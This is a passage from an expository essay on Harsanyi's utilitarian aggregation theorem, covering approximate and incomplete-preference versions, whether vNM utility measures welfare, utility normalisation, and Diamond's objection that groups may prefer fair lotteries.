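Actual groups probably violate these conditions now and then, and an exact theorem doesn't cover small violations. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento 2026) shows that small violations lead to proportionately small departures from a weighted sum of members' utilities. The paper weakens Pareto preference by a margin ε ≥ 0, so that if every member finds p at least as good as q, the group's utility for p may be lower than its utility for q by at most ε. This condition holds if and only if some weighted sum of members' utilities, with no negative weights, is within ε/2 of the group's utility for every lottery.

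The group that values both friends going at 6 is a convenient test. Its largest violation is the gap of 0.5 between the two coins. So ε is 0.5, and there should be a weighted sum that is never off by more than 0.25. Weights of 3.5 and 2.5, with a constant of −0.25, achieve this:

| Outcome | Group's utility | Weighted sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither goes | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Only the first goes | 3 | 3.25 | −0.25 |
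| Only the second goes | 2 | 2.25 | −0.25 |
| Both go | 6 | 5.75 | 0.25 |

No weighted sum does better. Any such sum gives the two coins the same value, and the group's values for them are 0.5 apart, so the sum must differ from the group's value for at least one coin by at least 0.25. More generally, Nascimento proves that when there are finitely many outcomes, and in many infinite cases too, the distance to the nearest weighted sum with non-negative weights is exactly half the largest violation of Pareto preference.

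Doubling all the group's utilities doubles ε without changing any preference, so ε means little by itself. Nascimento therefore measures it against the gap in group utility between two reference options. If we use the group's best and worst outcomes, whose utilities differ by 6, the violation is a twelfth of the gap.

We can express this fraction in terms of the group's choices. Suppose the coin that sends exactly one friend has a 1 in 13 chance of being replaced by the best outcome, and the coin that sends both or neither has a 1 in 13 chance of being replaced by the worst. The group is then indifferent between them, since both are worth 36/13. Offsetting a larger violation would take a larger chance.

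Pareto indifference also has an approximate version, which Nascimento derives by adding, for every member, an imaginary member with exactly the opposite preferences. All members of the enlarged group can find p at least as good as q only if the real members are indifferent between them, so Pareto preference for the enlarged group amounts to Pareto indifference for the original one. The weights in the enlarged group are non-negative, but a positive weight on an imaginary member is equivalent to a negative weight on the real one, so Pareto indifference leaves the signs of the real members' weights open.

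The theorem is trivial if ε is as large as the range of the group's utility, because a constant halfway between the best and worst values is close enough. Nascimento gives an example with three outcomes. One member cares only about getting the first outcome and the other only about avoiding it, so both are indifferent between the second and third. The group values the outcomes at 0, α and 1. If α is 0.9, the largest violation is 0.1, and a weighted sum comes within 0.05 of the group's utility. If α is 0, the largest violation is 1, and no weighted sum approximates the group's utility better than the constant 0.5.

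Positive weights are harder to guarantee when Pareto holds only approximately. In Nascimento's example, a one-member group satisfies an approximate version of strong Pareto with a margin of 1. If the member has zero weight, the largest and smallest errors of the approximation differ by exactly 1, which is within the margin. For any positive weight a, they differ by at least √(1 + a²), which exceeds it. To guarantee positive weights, Nascimento has to extend the condition to sequences of options.

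A close approximation can still give the wrong choice. The weighted sum in the table gives the two coins the same value, but the group prefers one of them. In general, the sum is guaranteed to predict the group's choice between two lotteries only when its values for them differ by more than ε.

### When members cannot rank every pair

So far, every member has been able to compare any two lotteries. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, drop this assumption for both the members and the group, describing each by a set of utility functions instead of a single one. A person finds p at least as good as q only if every function in their set gives p at least as high an expected utility. If the functions disagree, the person does not rank the two. The person may be undecided, or an observer may have too little evidence to work out their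 preferences.

Under Pareto preference, a looser form of Harsanyi's result holds. Each utility function in the group's set is a weighted sum of one function from each member's set, with no negative weights. This result needs a technical assumption, which a version of minimal agreement can guarantee. The weights may differ from one group function to another. The group may also have just one function, and so rank every pair of lotteries, even if none of its members can.

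Pareto indifference now imposes less on the group, because people with several utility functions are rarely indifferent. All of their functions have to give the two lotteries exactly the same value. Danan and colleagues illustrate the consequence with four outcomes. The first member and the group have one utility function each. The second member has the two functions shown below and every average of them:

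| Utility function | Outcome w | Outcome x | Outcome y | Outcome z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second member, function a | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second member, function b | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Group | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

No two different lotteries leave both members indifferent, so Pareto indifference holds trivially. If the group's utility were a weighted sum using just one of the second member's functions, the values for w would make the constant zero, those for y would give the first member a weight of 1, and those for z would give the second member a weight of 1. The second member's utility for x would then have to be 3 for the group's to reach 4, but it lies between −1 and 1. We can reproduce the group's numbers only by using two of the second member's functions, adding twice function a to the first member's function and subtracting function b. Danan and colleagues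 prove that, under Pareto indifference, the group's utility generally takes this form, in which each member may enter the sum through two functions, one with a weight of zero or more and the other with a weight of zero or less.

A group can also satisfy Pareto preference while preferring one policy to another that no member thinks it at least matches. Suppose one person prefers policy A to policy B by 1 unit of utility. A second person is undecided, with one utility function that puts A ahead by 2 and another that puts B ahead by 3. A group that gives both people equal weight and uses only the second person's function that favours B will prefer B by 2 units. This group satisfies Pareto preference because its utility is a sum with positive weights, yet neither person thinks B is at least as good as A.

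Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, propose a condition that excludes such choices. If no member finds p at least as good as q, the group must not do so either. Their earlier paper, *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025), gives an equivalent statement, that whenever the group finds p at least as good as q, at least one member must agree. They call the condition Pareto*. It is the same as weak Pareto when the group and all its members can rank every pair.

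The theorem for Pareto* mirrors the one by Danan and colleagues. Kurata and Nakamura assume that there are two outcomes such that every function of every member ranks the same one higher. Pareto* then holds exactly when, however one function is picked from each member's set, the group's set contains a weighted sum of the picked functions, with no negative weights and at least one positive weight. Pareto preference also requires every function in the group's set to come from some combination of members' functions, but it lets the group leave some combinations out, which Pareto* does not.

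In the policy example, a group with equal weights must therefore keep both a function that puts A ahead by 3 and one that puts B ahead by 2, so it is undecided. It could instead choose A by giving the second person zero weight, but it could not choose B.

McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019), in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, consider a condition that would block A as well. Under this condition, if one member cannot compare two options and all the others find the first at least as good, the group must not find the first at least as good. Together with Pareto*, this forces the group to be undecided between A and B. The condition gives a veto to any member who cannot compare the options, which may suit a moral theory better than a committee that has to decide by a deadline.

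McCarthy and colleagues also drop continuity, which allows for a person who values fame and love infinitely more than money, so that money only breaks ties. They represent such preferences with lists of numbers and more general objects, because single numbers are not enough. Under Pareto indifference, the group's values are still a linear function of its members' values, and stronger Pareto conditions still restrict the signs. The additive form of Harsanyi's theorem therefore depends on neither completeness nor continuity.

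Completeness affects whether the group has a single utility function. Suppose two people have the same set of utility functions and are undecided about the same options. Pareto preference would let the group adopt just one of these functions and rank everything. Kurata and Nakamura show that Pareto* prevents this by requiring the group to keep every function that all its members share, up to a change of zero point and unit. If the group also satisfies Pareto preference, its set of functions must match its members' set, so it is undecided exactly when they are.

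## Where do the weights come from, and does the sum measure the group's welfare?

In the concert example, the weights of 3 and 2 look like a judgement that the first friend matters more. But they depend on our arbitrary decision to give each friend a utility of 1 for a ticket, and other scales produce different weights:

| First friend's utility from a ticket | Second friend's utility from a ticket | First weight | Second weight |
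|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 3 | 20 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The group values a ticket for the first friend at 3 and a ticket for the second at 2 in every row, so its ranking of lotteries is the same throughout. But the weights seem to favour the first friend in the top row, the second in the middle row and neither in the bottom row.

The group's own trade-off stays fixed: it is indifferent between a ticket for the second friend and a two-thirds chance of a ticket for the first. Two outsiders could share this ranking for different reasons. One might think that the friends would enjoy the concert equally, but give the first friend's enjoyment one and a half times as much weight. The other might give their enjoyment equal weight, but think that the first would enjoy the concert one and a half times as much. Both would make the same choices among lotteries, so we cannot use the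 theorem to compare one friend's gain with the other's.

### Is vNM utility the same as welfare?

A second problem is that vNM utility may not measure welfare, even for one person. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) quotes the economist Amartya Sen's 1977 complaint that Harsanyi had derived "only linearity" and not utilitarianism. Classical utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham wanted to add up welfare, but vNM utility represents only how people rank lotteries, and people may be cautious about their own welfare. Someone might prefer a moderately good life for certain to an even chance of a wonderful or a poor one, though the gamble offers more welfare on average. That person's vNM utility is then a concave function of their welfare.

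Suppose that two people's vNM utilities are the square roots of their welfare, and that the group adds these utilities with equal weights.

| Option | Welfare | Total welfare | vNM utilities | Sum of vNM utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 and 0 | 16 | 4 and 0 | 4 |
| B | 9 and 4 | 13 | 3 and 2 | 5 |

A classical utilitarian would choose A, but the group chooses B. The group satisfies all of Harsanyi's conditions, yet it gives extra weight to the welfare of people who are badly off, a view philosophers call prioritarianism.

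Weymark added in 1991 that the sum itself depends on how we choose to record utilities. The seats with a poor view were worth 0.4 to the first friend, 0.7 to the second and 2.6 to the group. If we record the square of each friend's utility instead, the numbers become 0.16 and 0.49, and the group's value is 3√0.16 + 2√0.49. The friends' preferences and the group's have not changed, but the group's value is no longer a weighted sum of the recorded numbers. Mongin suggests that one reason to keep the vNM numbers is that others would give a different result for each person's absolute risk aversion. But d'Aspremont and Mongin later acknowledge that we can recover this information from any numbers that represent the same ranking of lotteries, by first converting them back.

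Neither objection affects whether we can describe the group as one maximiser. The group that chooses B ranks every lottery by the expected value of a single function, just as an individual would, whether or not that function measures welfare. We can predict a committee's choices from the function alone, but to argue that the committee ought to maximise total welfare, as Harsanyi wanted to, we also need to answer Sen's objection.

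### Did "welfare" have a precise meaning?

Harsanyi replied that Sen would have us maximise a weighted sum of vNM utilities while refusing to call them welfare, and dismissed this as a "camouflage operation". Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, suggests that the two may have disagreed about what gives a quantity meaning. Harsanyi perhaps thought a quantity is meaningful only if it can be measured, as utility can be through choices among lotteries. Sen was content to rely on introspection. Greaves finds the measurement standard too strict, because physicists cannot define mass or force by measurement without using other theoretical terms. She finds the introspective standard too lax, because people can believe they grasp a question that has no definite content.

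Greaves argues that terms like "well-being" had no precise quantitative meaning before decision theory. Similarly, everyone can tell which of two cubic packages is bigger, but "twice as big" could refer to the length of a side, the area of a face or the volume, and ordinary usage does not settle which. We may likewise agree about which of two lives is better for someone without knowing exactly what would make one improvement twice as large as another. If so, Harsanyi could stipulate that vNM utility is the measure. Given that stipulation and his premises, the theorem supports utilitarianism, but the weights may be unequal.

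This defence would fail if "well-being" already referred to some other scale, and Greaves considers three candidates:

- We could count the distinguishable levels of happiness between two states.
- We could use the physical quantity that underlies happiness, such as the rate at which certain neurons fire.
- We could divide a life into components such as health and education, and add up their separate contributions.

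The first two assume that only happiness matters, and neither is guaranteed to match how much an improvement matters to someone. The third requires the components to contribute independently, which is implausible. The vNM scale at least comes from judgements about which risks are worth taking for an improvement.

Greaves calls this case inconclusive, and there is some evidence against it. Mongin, citing a 1990 survey, reports that people's vNM utilities mostly do not match the strengths of preference that experimenters measure by other means. People therefore seem to have a sense of how strong their preferences are that is separate from their attitude to risk. Greaves could answer that this sense is too rough to define a scale. But if it rules out the vNM scale, Harsanyi's stipulation changes the meaning of "welfare" instead of making it precise.

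### An argument from utilitarianism without risk

Fleurbaey and Mongin accept Sen's demand for an independent measure of welfare. They imagine a classical utilitarian who already has such a measure for each person and ranks sure outcomes by total welfare. They require only that each person's measure rank sure outcomes as that person does, so the person's vNM utility could still be any increasing function of it. Their crucial assumption is that the utilitarian can extend the total-welfare ranking to lotteries while satisfying the vNM axioms and Pareto indifference.

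With the square-root utilities above, this is impossible. The utilitarian is indifferent between giving the two people welfare levels of 16 and 0 and giving them 0 and 16, since the total is 16 either way. By independence, a fair coin toss between these outcomes is as good as either. The toss gives each person an expected vNM utility of 2, the same as a welfare level of 4 for certain. Both people are therefore indifferent between the toss and an outcome that gives each 4, so the utilitarian must be indifferent too. But that outcome totals only 8, which the utilitarian ranks below 16.

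The general proof rules out every curved relationship between welfare and vNM utility. Write w₁ and w₂ for the two people's welfare. By Harsanyi's theorem, the extended ranking has a utility function of the form g₁(w₁) + g₂(w₂), where each g is one person's weighted vNM utility, written as a function of that person's welfare. On sure outcomes, this sum must depend only on total welfare. It therefore cannot change if we take one unit of welfare from the second person and give it to the first, which means that

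g₁(w₁ + 1) − g₁(w₁) = g₂(w₂) − g₂(w₂ − 1).

The left side does not depend on w₂, and the right side does not depend on w₁, so both must be constant. The same is true for transfers of any size. If the functions are also continuous, both graphs must be straight lines with the same slope, so each person's vNM utility is their welfare with a different zero point and unit. So any other group ranking that satisfies Harsanyi's conditions maximises a weighted sum of welfare, though the weights may be unequal. The proof requires the two people's welfare levels to vary independently over some range.

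Greaves objects that this argument presupposes a definite measure of welfare that does not depend on vNM utility. Without one, the extra symbols have no interpretation. But Sen claimed to have such a measure, so it seems fair to presuppose one in a reply to him. The argument then implies that if people are cautious about their own welfare, a classical utilitarian who faces risk must either violate one of the vNM axioms or sometimes prefer one lottery to another when everyone affected is indifferent between them. Fleurbaey and Mongin acknowledge that some critics have independent reasons to reject these conditions.

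### Weights that do not depend on members' tastes

Sen also wanted the weights to be independent of the utility functions the group adds up. But Harsanyi's theorem starts with one fixed set of preferences, so if the second friend grew tired of the band, the theorem would let the group adopt entirely new weights.

Mongin therefore considers rules that produce a group ranking for every possible combination of members' vNM utility functions. Besides the vNM axioms for the group and Pareto indifference, these rules must satisfy a version of Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which the group's ranking of two lotteries may depend only on the utilities members assign to those two. With at least three possible outcomes, these conditions imply that the group must treat a lottery worth 1 to the first friend and 0 to the second the same way whatever the friends' tastes are. So the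 same ranking of lists of utilities applies in every case, with one set of weights, unique up to a common multiple.

These rules take utility numbers as inputs, so the group's ranking can change when the numbers change but nobody's preferences do. In the restaurant table, for example, doubling the third colleague's numbers put z first. We could prevent this by requiring that rescaling one member's utilities never affect the group's ranking. But Mongin proves that, given strong Pareto and independence of irrelevant alternatives, the group would then always follow a single member's strict preferences.

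Suppose that two members have positive weights, and that a change would give one a gain of 1 and the other a loss of 1. If the group favours the change, multiplying the loser's utilities by a large enough number reverses the group's preference. If the group opposes it, multiplying the gainer's utilities does the same. So a group that counts more than one member needs either comparisons between people or some information about other alternatives.

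Mongin finds it hard to say which of Harsanyi's premises contains the comparison. The philosopher John Broome points to completeness, since a group that can rank every pair of options must be able to rank those where one member gains and another loses. Mongin thinks other premises contribute too, including the assumption that the group has utility functions to work with.

d'Aspremont and Mongin keep the members' preferences fixed and vary only the vNM utility functions that represent them. They add a condition called anonymity, under which the group is indifferent if members exchange utility levels. For example, utilities of 1 and 0 must be as good as 0 and 1. Together with strong Pareto and independence, this makes all the weights equal. But if a ticket gives each friend a utility of 1, equal weights make the group indifferent about who goes, whereas if the first friend's ticket is worth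 3 and the second's is worth 2, the group prefers to send the first. Anonymity requires the group to count everyone's units equally, but it does not say how large the units are. d'Aspremont and Mongin conclude that their version of the theorem is no better or worse as an ethical argument than earlier derivations of utilitarianism, which explicitly assume that units are comparable.

### Comparisons by an impartial observer or a common yardstick

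In 1953, Harsanyi proposed imagining an observer who has an equal chance of being each member of the group, with that member's tastes as well as circumstances. Greaves states the result for an observer who satisfies the vNM axioms and, when certain to be a particular member, ranks lotteries as that member does. Such an observer ranks prospects for the group by a sum of the members' vNM utilities.

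The equal chances make the observer impartial, but the units come from the observer's own comparisons between lives. If the observer thinks a ticket matters one and a half times as much in the first friend's life as in the second's, the ratio is again 3 to 2. Another observer, equally impartial, might think it matters the same in both lives and so be indifferent about which friend goes.

We could instead measure everyone's gains in units of the same good, but then the ranking of options can depend on which good we choose. Suppose one person gains 1 unit of utility from each dollar and 3 from each bottle of wine, while another gains 2 from each dollar and 1 from each bottle. We can give the first person a bottle or the second person $2. If we measure in dollars, giving the bottle is better, because it is worth $3 to the first person. If we measure in bottles, giving the $2 is better, because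 it is worth four bottles to the second person.

In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Philipp Peitler and Karl Schlag use a similar example to criticise consumer surplus, a standard measure that adds up consumers' gains in money. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) traces the indeterminacy of Harsanyi's weights to this choice of yardstick, because each person's weight is the reciprocal of the utility they get from one unit of the yardstick.

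Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, try to avoid comparing the strength of people's preferences. They prove that one such method, judging a price change by the median amount consumers would pay for it, violates Harsanyi's Pareto condition. They therefore aggregate people's probabilities of choosing each option instead of their rankings. The group then chooses as if it drew a utility function at random for each decision, so it no longer resembles a person with one fixed ranking.

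### Giving everyone the same range

Another common method, called relative utilitarianism, is to set each member's worst outcome at 0 and best outcome at 1, then add the utilities with equal weights. The original restaurant table used this method. Mennen, who applies Harsanyi's theorem to the goals of an AI acting for humanity in *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, also proposes that people agree on some normalisation before adding utilities.

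Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Collective decisions under uncertainty*, discuss a condition that plays an important part in deriving this method. It says that a new outcome must not change the ranking of the old ones if it leaves every member's best and worst outcomes as they were. An outcome that does extend someone's range can make a difference. Suppose a fourth restaurant, v, opens. On the old scale it is worth 2 to the second colleague and 0 to the others, so the second colleague's other utilities are halved:

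| Restaurant | First | Second | Third | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| y | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.3 |
| z | 0 | 0.15 | 1 | 1.15 |
| v | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Before v opened, y won with 1.8. Now x wins, although v comes last. The second colleague likes x least, so the opening of a restaurant they love has left them worse off.

Whether v should count when it is not on offer depends on which alternatives define people's ranges. Peitler and Schlag discuss a choice for five kindergarten children. Under one option, four get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under the other, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If we normalise utilities over these two options alone, the extra toy is worth a full unit to each of the four children, and the fatal option wins by 4 to 1. If we also consider outcomes in which one of the other children dies, the extra toy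 is worth almost nothing on their scales, and the cure wins.

Peitler and Schlag derive two rules, one that normalises utilities over the options on offer and one that normalises them over everything possible in the setting. Both rules use the notion of a comparable alternative, one that every member finds exactly as good as some lottery, possibly a different one for each member, over the alternatives already under consideration. The first rule lets the group's ranking change when options are removed, unless those options are comparable to the ones that remain. The second lets preferences over options not on offer affect the ranking, unless those options are comparable to the other possible alternatives.

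To show how the first rule makes the weights equal, we can add three imaginary meals to the example of the three original restaurants. Each colleague finds a different one of these meals as good as their favourite restaurant, and the other two as bad as their least favourite. We first treat the meals as the only options. If the first two colleagues exchanged preferences, anonymity would require the group's ranking to stay the same. But the exchange also swaps the roles of their two meals, so a group that preferred one before would have to prefer the other afterwards. The group must therefore be indifferent between those two meals and, by the same argument, between all three.

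Adding the restaurants to the menu does not extend anyone's range, so the group remains indifferent between the meals. By Harsanyi's theorem, the group maximises a weighted sum, and the value of each meal is the weight of the colleague who loves it. The three weights must therefore be equal, and they stay equal when we remove the meals. Such meals need not exist, because the first rule ignores preferences over options that are not on offer. The proof assumes at least 2n + 4 possible alternatives for n members, or 10 for the three colleagues. With fewer than 2n + 1, other rules also satisfy the conditions.

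The choice of method can change a policy recommendation. In another of Peitler and Schlag's examples, a monopolist with no production costs sells to equal numbers of students and adults. It would charge students $20 and adults $35 if it could set separate prices, and everyone $30 otherwise. The table gives each group's total consumer surplus, with each member's normalised utility in brackets. A utility of 1 means getting the product at cost, here free, and 0 means facing a price so high that no one in the group buys it.

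| Pricing | Students | Adults | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prices | $10,000 (0.25) | $61,250 (0.25) | $71,250 |
| Single price | $2,500 (0.06) | $80,000 (0.33) | $82,500 |

Total surplus is higher with the single price, while normalised utility is higher with separate prices if students make up at least about 29% of buyers. If the product were free, the adults' surplus would be $245,000 and the students' $40,000, but normalisation treats these as equal gains per person. Treating them as equal is reasonable if adults would pay more only because they have more money, but not if they want the product more.

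## Should a group obey the independence axiom at all?

Suppose the two friends have an equal claim to a single concert ticket. Each has utility 1 with the ticket and 0 without it, and the group is indifferent about which of them goes. It could give the ticket to the first friend or toss a fair coin. Many people would toss the coin, because that gives both friends a chance. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond used an example like this to argue that a group should not follow expected utility theory. Mongin and Pivato trace it to earlier work by Robert Strotz.

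Under the independence axiom, a mixture of two equally good options is exactly as good as either, so the axiom rules out preferring the coin toss. Diamond is therefore objecting to the premise that Harsanyi's theorem uses to derive its weighted sum.

Public bodies sometimes draw lots. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, recall the case of Holmes, a seaman who helped evict passengers from an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge thought the crew should have drawn lots, both because the people on board had equal rights and because a lottery guards against partiality. Only the argument from equal rights conflicts with independence, because a group that maximises a weighted sum of utilities can still draw lots if it expects a biased official to choose badly.

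### When mixtures are better than their parts

A simple rule that favours the coin is to multiply the members' expected utilities, W = U₁ × U₂.

| Option | First friend's expected utility | Second friend's expected utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket to the first | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ticket to the second | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

If the first friend gets the ticket with probability p, the product is p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half. Economists call this preference strictly convex, meaning that a mixture of equally good options is better than either of them. A person who satisfies the vNM axioms never has this preference. No utility function on outcomes can reproduce the last column, because both outcomes would need a utility of 0, and an even lottery between them would then have an expected utility of 0, not 0.25.

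The product rule satisfies Pareto indifference, because it depends only on the members' expected utilities. But it violates strong Pareto with the numbers above. If nobody gets the ticket, the product is also 0, so the group would be indifferent between giving the ticket to the first friend and tearing it up.

We can fix this by giving each friend utility 2 with the ticket and 1 without it. Tearing up the ticket is then worth 1, giving it to either friend is worth 2, and the coin is worth 2.25. But the choice of zero point now matters, as it did when the group ranked outcomes by the lower utility. Adding 1 to only the first friend's original utilities would make the product 0 if the first friend went and 1 if the second did.

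### What Epstein and Segal put in place of independence

Epstein and Segal look for all the group rankings that value randomisation in a systematic way. They keep the vNM axioms for the members, and they require the group's ranking to be complete, transitive and continuous and to satisfy strong Pareto. In place of independence they put two conditions:

- Mixture symmetry: if the group finds two lotteries equally good, it is indifferent between mixing them in the proportions α and 1 − α and mixing them in the proportions 1 − α and α.
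- Randomisation preference: if the group finds two lotteries equally good, but one member prefers the first and another prefers the second, the group prefers an even mixture to either lottery.

*Mixture Symmetry and Quadratic Utility* (Chew, Epstein and Segal 1991) introduced mixture symmetry for individual choice. Under this axiom, if two lotteries are equally good, a mixture of them stays equally good when their probabilities are swapped. Independence is stronger because it requires both mixtures to be as good as the original lotteries. The argument for applying mixture symmetry to a group is that if two people's claims balance, preferring a two-thirds chance for one to a two-thirds chance for the other would be a bias.

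A stronger version would let us exchange the probabilities of two equally good lotteries even when the mixture includes a third, equally good lottery. Epstein and Segal reject it because the third lottery may be the same as one of the other two. The condition would then make every mixture of the two lotteries equally good, so tossing a coin between them would be no better than choosing either one outright.

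Their theorem is that a group satisfies all these conditions exactly when we can represent its ranking by a quadratic function of the members' expected utilities that is strictly increasing and strictly quasi-concave (the property that makes even mixtures of equally good options better). For two members, a quadratic function has the form

W = aU₁² + bU₂² + cU₁U₂ + dU₁ + eU₂.

We can see why a quadratic function works by mixing two equally good lotteries and raising the probability of the first from 0 to 1. Each member's expected utility changes at a constant rate, so W traces a parabola, or a straight line if the squared terms cancel. Because the lotteries are equally good, the parabola has the same height at both ends and is therefore symmetric about its midpoint, as mixture symmetry requires. If it opens downwards, it peaks at the midpoint, as randomisation preference requires. Proving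 that only quadratic functions work is harder, and Epstein and Segal rely on the earlier work on individuals for this.

They illustrate the range of possibilities with a family of functions that treat all members alike. For two members with positive utilities, it is

W = λ(U₁² + U₂²) + 2U₁U₂, with λ from 0 up to but not including 1.

At λ = 0 this ranks options like the product rule. As λ approaches 1, it approaches (U₁ + U₂)², which ranks options like the plain sum. We can also write W as a multiple of

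(mean of U₁ and U₂)² − K × (variance of U₁ and U₂), where K = (1 − λ)/(1 + λ).

So λ determines how much average utility the group will give up to make its members' prospects more equal. Suppose that holding a toss risks losing the ticket, and that utilities are again 2 with a ticket and 1 without. Under the product rule, the group would accept a risk of up to about 17% rather than give the ticket to the first friend outright. With λ at one half, it would accept up to about 6%.

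These trade-offs are meaningful only if we can compare the friends' utilities, including their zero points. Mongin and Pivato add that Sen's doubts about whether vNM utility measures welfare apply to the quadratic rule as much as to Harsanyi's sum.

### Equal prospects or equal results?

Diamond's example shows a concern for equality before the coin lands. Other egalitarians care about equality after it lands, and this leads to a different departure from Harsanyi. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, separate the two views with three lotteries like these, each settled by a fair coin:

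| Lottery | Utilities on heads | Utilities on tails | Expected utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 and 0 |
| Toss | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Shared fate | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0.5 and 0.5 |

An ex ante egalitarian prefers Toss to Fixed because Toss gives the friends equal prospects. Toss and Shared fate are equally good on this view, since each friend has the same prospect under both. The ex ante egalitarian can therefore keep Pareto indifference but must drop independence.

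An ex post egalitarian prefers Shared fate to Toss because the friends always end up equal. Both friends are indifferent between these lotteries, so this view violates Pareto indifference. But the group can still satisfy all the vNM axioms. For example, it could value each outcome at the lower of the two friends' utilities and maximise the expected value. Shared fate would score 0.5, and Toss and Fixed would both score 0. The group that assigned a value of 6 to both friends going to the concert had a preference of this kind.

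The analogy with an individual therefore fails in a different way on each view. An ex post egalitarian group can have an ordinary utility function on outcomes, but not one that is a weighted sum of its members' utilities. An ex ante egalitarian group defers to its members whenever they agree, but it does not maximise the expected value of any utility function on outcomes. A group that follows Harsanyi with equal weights is indifferent between all three lotteries.

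The two kinds of egalitarian can also have opposite preferences. In an example that Mongin and Pivato take from Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico, one option gives two people utilities of 3 and 1 for certain. The other uses a fair coin to decide which of them gets 4 and which gets 0. The coin gives both an expected utility of 2, so their prospects are equal, but however it lands, the gap between them is 4 rather than 2.

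Ex post egalitarianism can even go against a preference that everyone shares. Mongin and Pivato describe a coin toss that leaves one person with a utility of 9 and the other with 81, so each has an expected utility of 45. Another toss leaves one with 25 and the other with 64, for an expected utility of 44.5 each. Both people prefer the first toss. But if the group judges outcomes by the sum of the square roots of the two utilities, the first toss scores 12 and the second 13 however the coin lands, so the group chooses the second.

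This disagreement matters for public risks. According to Adler and Sanchirico, who favour the ex post view, governments that follow it will typically spend more on preventing pandemics, terrorist attacks and natural disasters, which pose a small risk to everyone but severely harm a few. Accepting this view means accepting that the position of the eventual victims can count against a policy even if everyone, including those victims, preferred it beforehand.

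Some economists have tried to combine the two views. In 1997, Elchanan Ben-Porath, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed averaging everyone's utilities over both sides of the coin with several sets of weights, and scoring each lottery by its lowest average. With weights from Mongin and Pivato, Shared fate scores 0.5, Toss 0.4 and Fixed 0.3. This satisfies both egalitarian intuitions, but the group violates independence and Pareto indifference. Marc Fleurbaey's 2010 proposal keeps expected utility for the group and applies the Pareto principle only when everyone faces the same fate or nobody faces any risk. It still ranks Toss and Fixed equally, so it does not answer Diamond's objection.

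### Harsanyi's replies

Harsanyi replied in 1975 that groups are not exempt from the standards of rationality that apply to individuals. Sen answered that this begs the question, because Diamond's example is meant to test whether those standards are right.

Harsanyi also doubted that a lottery run by officials could be any fairer than nature's "great biological lottery". Suppose one of two people must go to war, and they differ only in eye colour, one green and the other blue. A rule that always drafts the green-eyed person already leaves the choice to chance, because nobody chooses their eye colour. If we insist on tossing a coin as well, it seems we should also want to reshuffle people's genes at random, which few would accept.

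Epstein and Segal reply that their conditions favour a coin toss only if the group is indifferent between the options at the time. If society regards the distribution of genes as a lottery in which everyone has already had a fair chance, it is no longer indifferent about who has which genes, and reshuffling them would make things worse. They use organ failure to direct the objection at utilitarianism instead. Suppose transplants were free and safe, and the state could force a randomly chosen person to exchange organs with a patient. A utilitarian would be indifferent between forcing the exchange and leaving the patient ill, whereas a group that values fair chances could oppose the exchange because chance had already decided who would be ill.

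This makes a preference for randomisation coherent, but Epstein and Segal acknowledge that their model does not determine when the group should start counting past lotteries. Two societies could accept all the model's conditions and still disagree about the draft, because only one of them counts the lottery that determined people's eye colour.

### Could fairness be part of the outcome?

Another defence of independence is that Diamond's example describes its outcomes incompletely. Going to the concert after winning a fair toss is a different outcome from going because someone simply handed over the ticket. If we list these outcomes separately, the coin toss is no longer a mixture of the two original allocations, so independence does not require the group to treat it like them.

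Suppose that losing a fair toss is worth 0.25 to the loser, because it is better than being passed over. The toss then gives the two friends utilities of either (1, 0.25) or (0.25, 1), so each has an expected utility of 0.625. The sum is 1.25, compared with 1 if the ticket goes to the first friend without a toss. A group that adds up utilities will therefore toss the coin without violating any of Harsanyi's premises.

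This works only if fair treatment matters to the friends themselves. If it doesn't, Pareto indifference again implies that tossing the coin adds no value. Someone who thinks a fair procedure is valuable even if it benefits nobody must still give up one of the premises.

The new descriptions also create a problem for the proof of Harsanyi's theorem, which requires that outcomes can be mixed in any proportions. One such mixture would give a 90% chance of "the first friend wins a fair toss" and a 10% chance of "the second friend wins a fair toss". But a toss that the first friend wins 90% of the time is not fair, so this lottery cannot exist. If we exclude such lotteries, we can no longer assume that the members' utilities have a convex range. Mongin and Pivato see a similar difficulty in a related debate about probabilities, where redefining outcomes conflicts with the rich set of options that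 the theorems need.

We can explain away any violation of independence by dividing outcomes more finely, so the axiom restricts a group's choices only once we have decided which differences between outcomes count. And if the members' utilities already include fairness, a weighted sum of them can favour the same policies as an egalitarian rule. The theorem's formula then no longer distinguishes Harsanyi's view from Diamond's.

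### Why not toss the coin again?

Suppose the group tosses the coin and the first friend wins. If the group then reapplies the product rule, giving the first friend the ticket is worth 0 and another toss is worth 0.25, so the group tosses again. The same reasoning applies after every toss, so nobody ever goes to the concert. Critics say that a preference for the coin therefore makes the group inconsistent over time.

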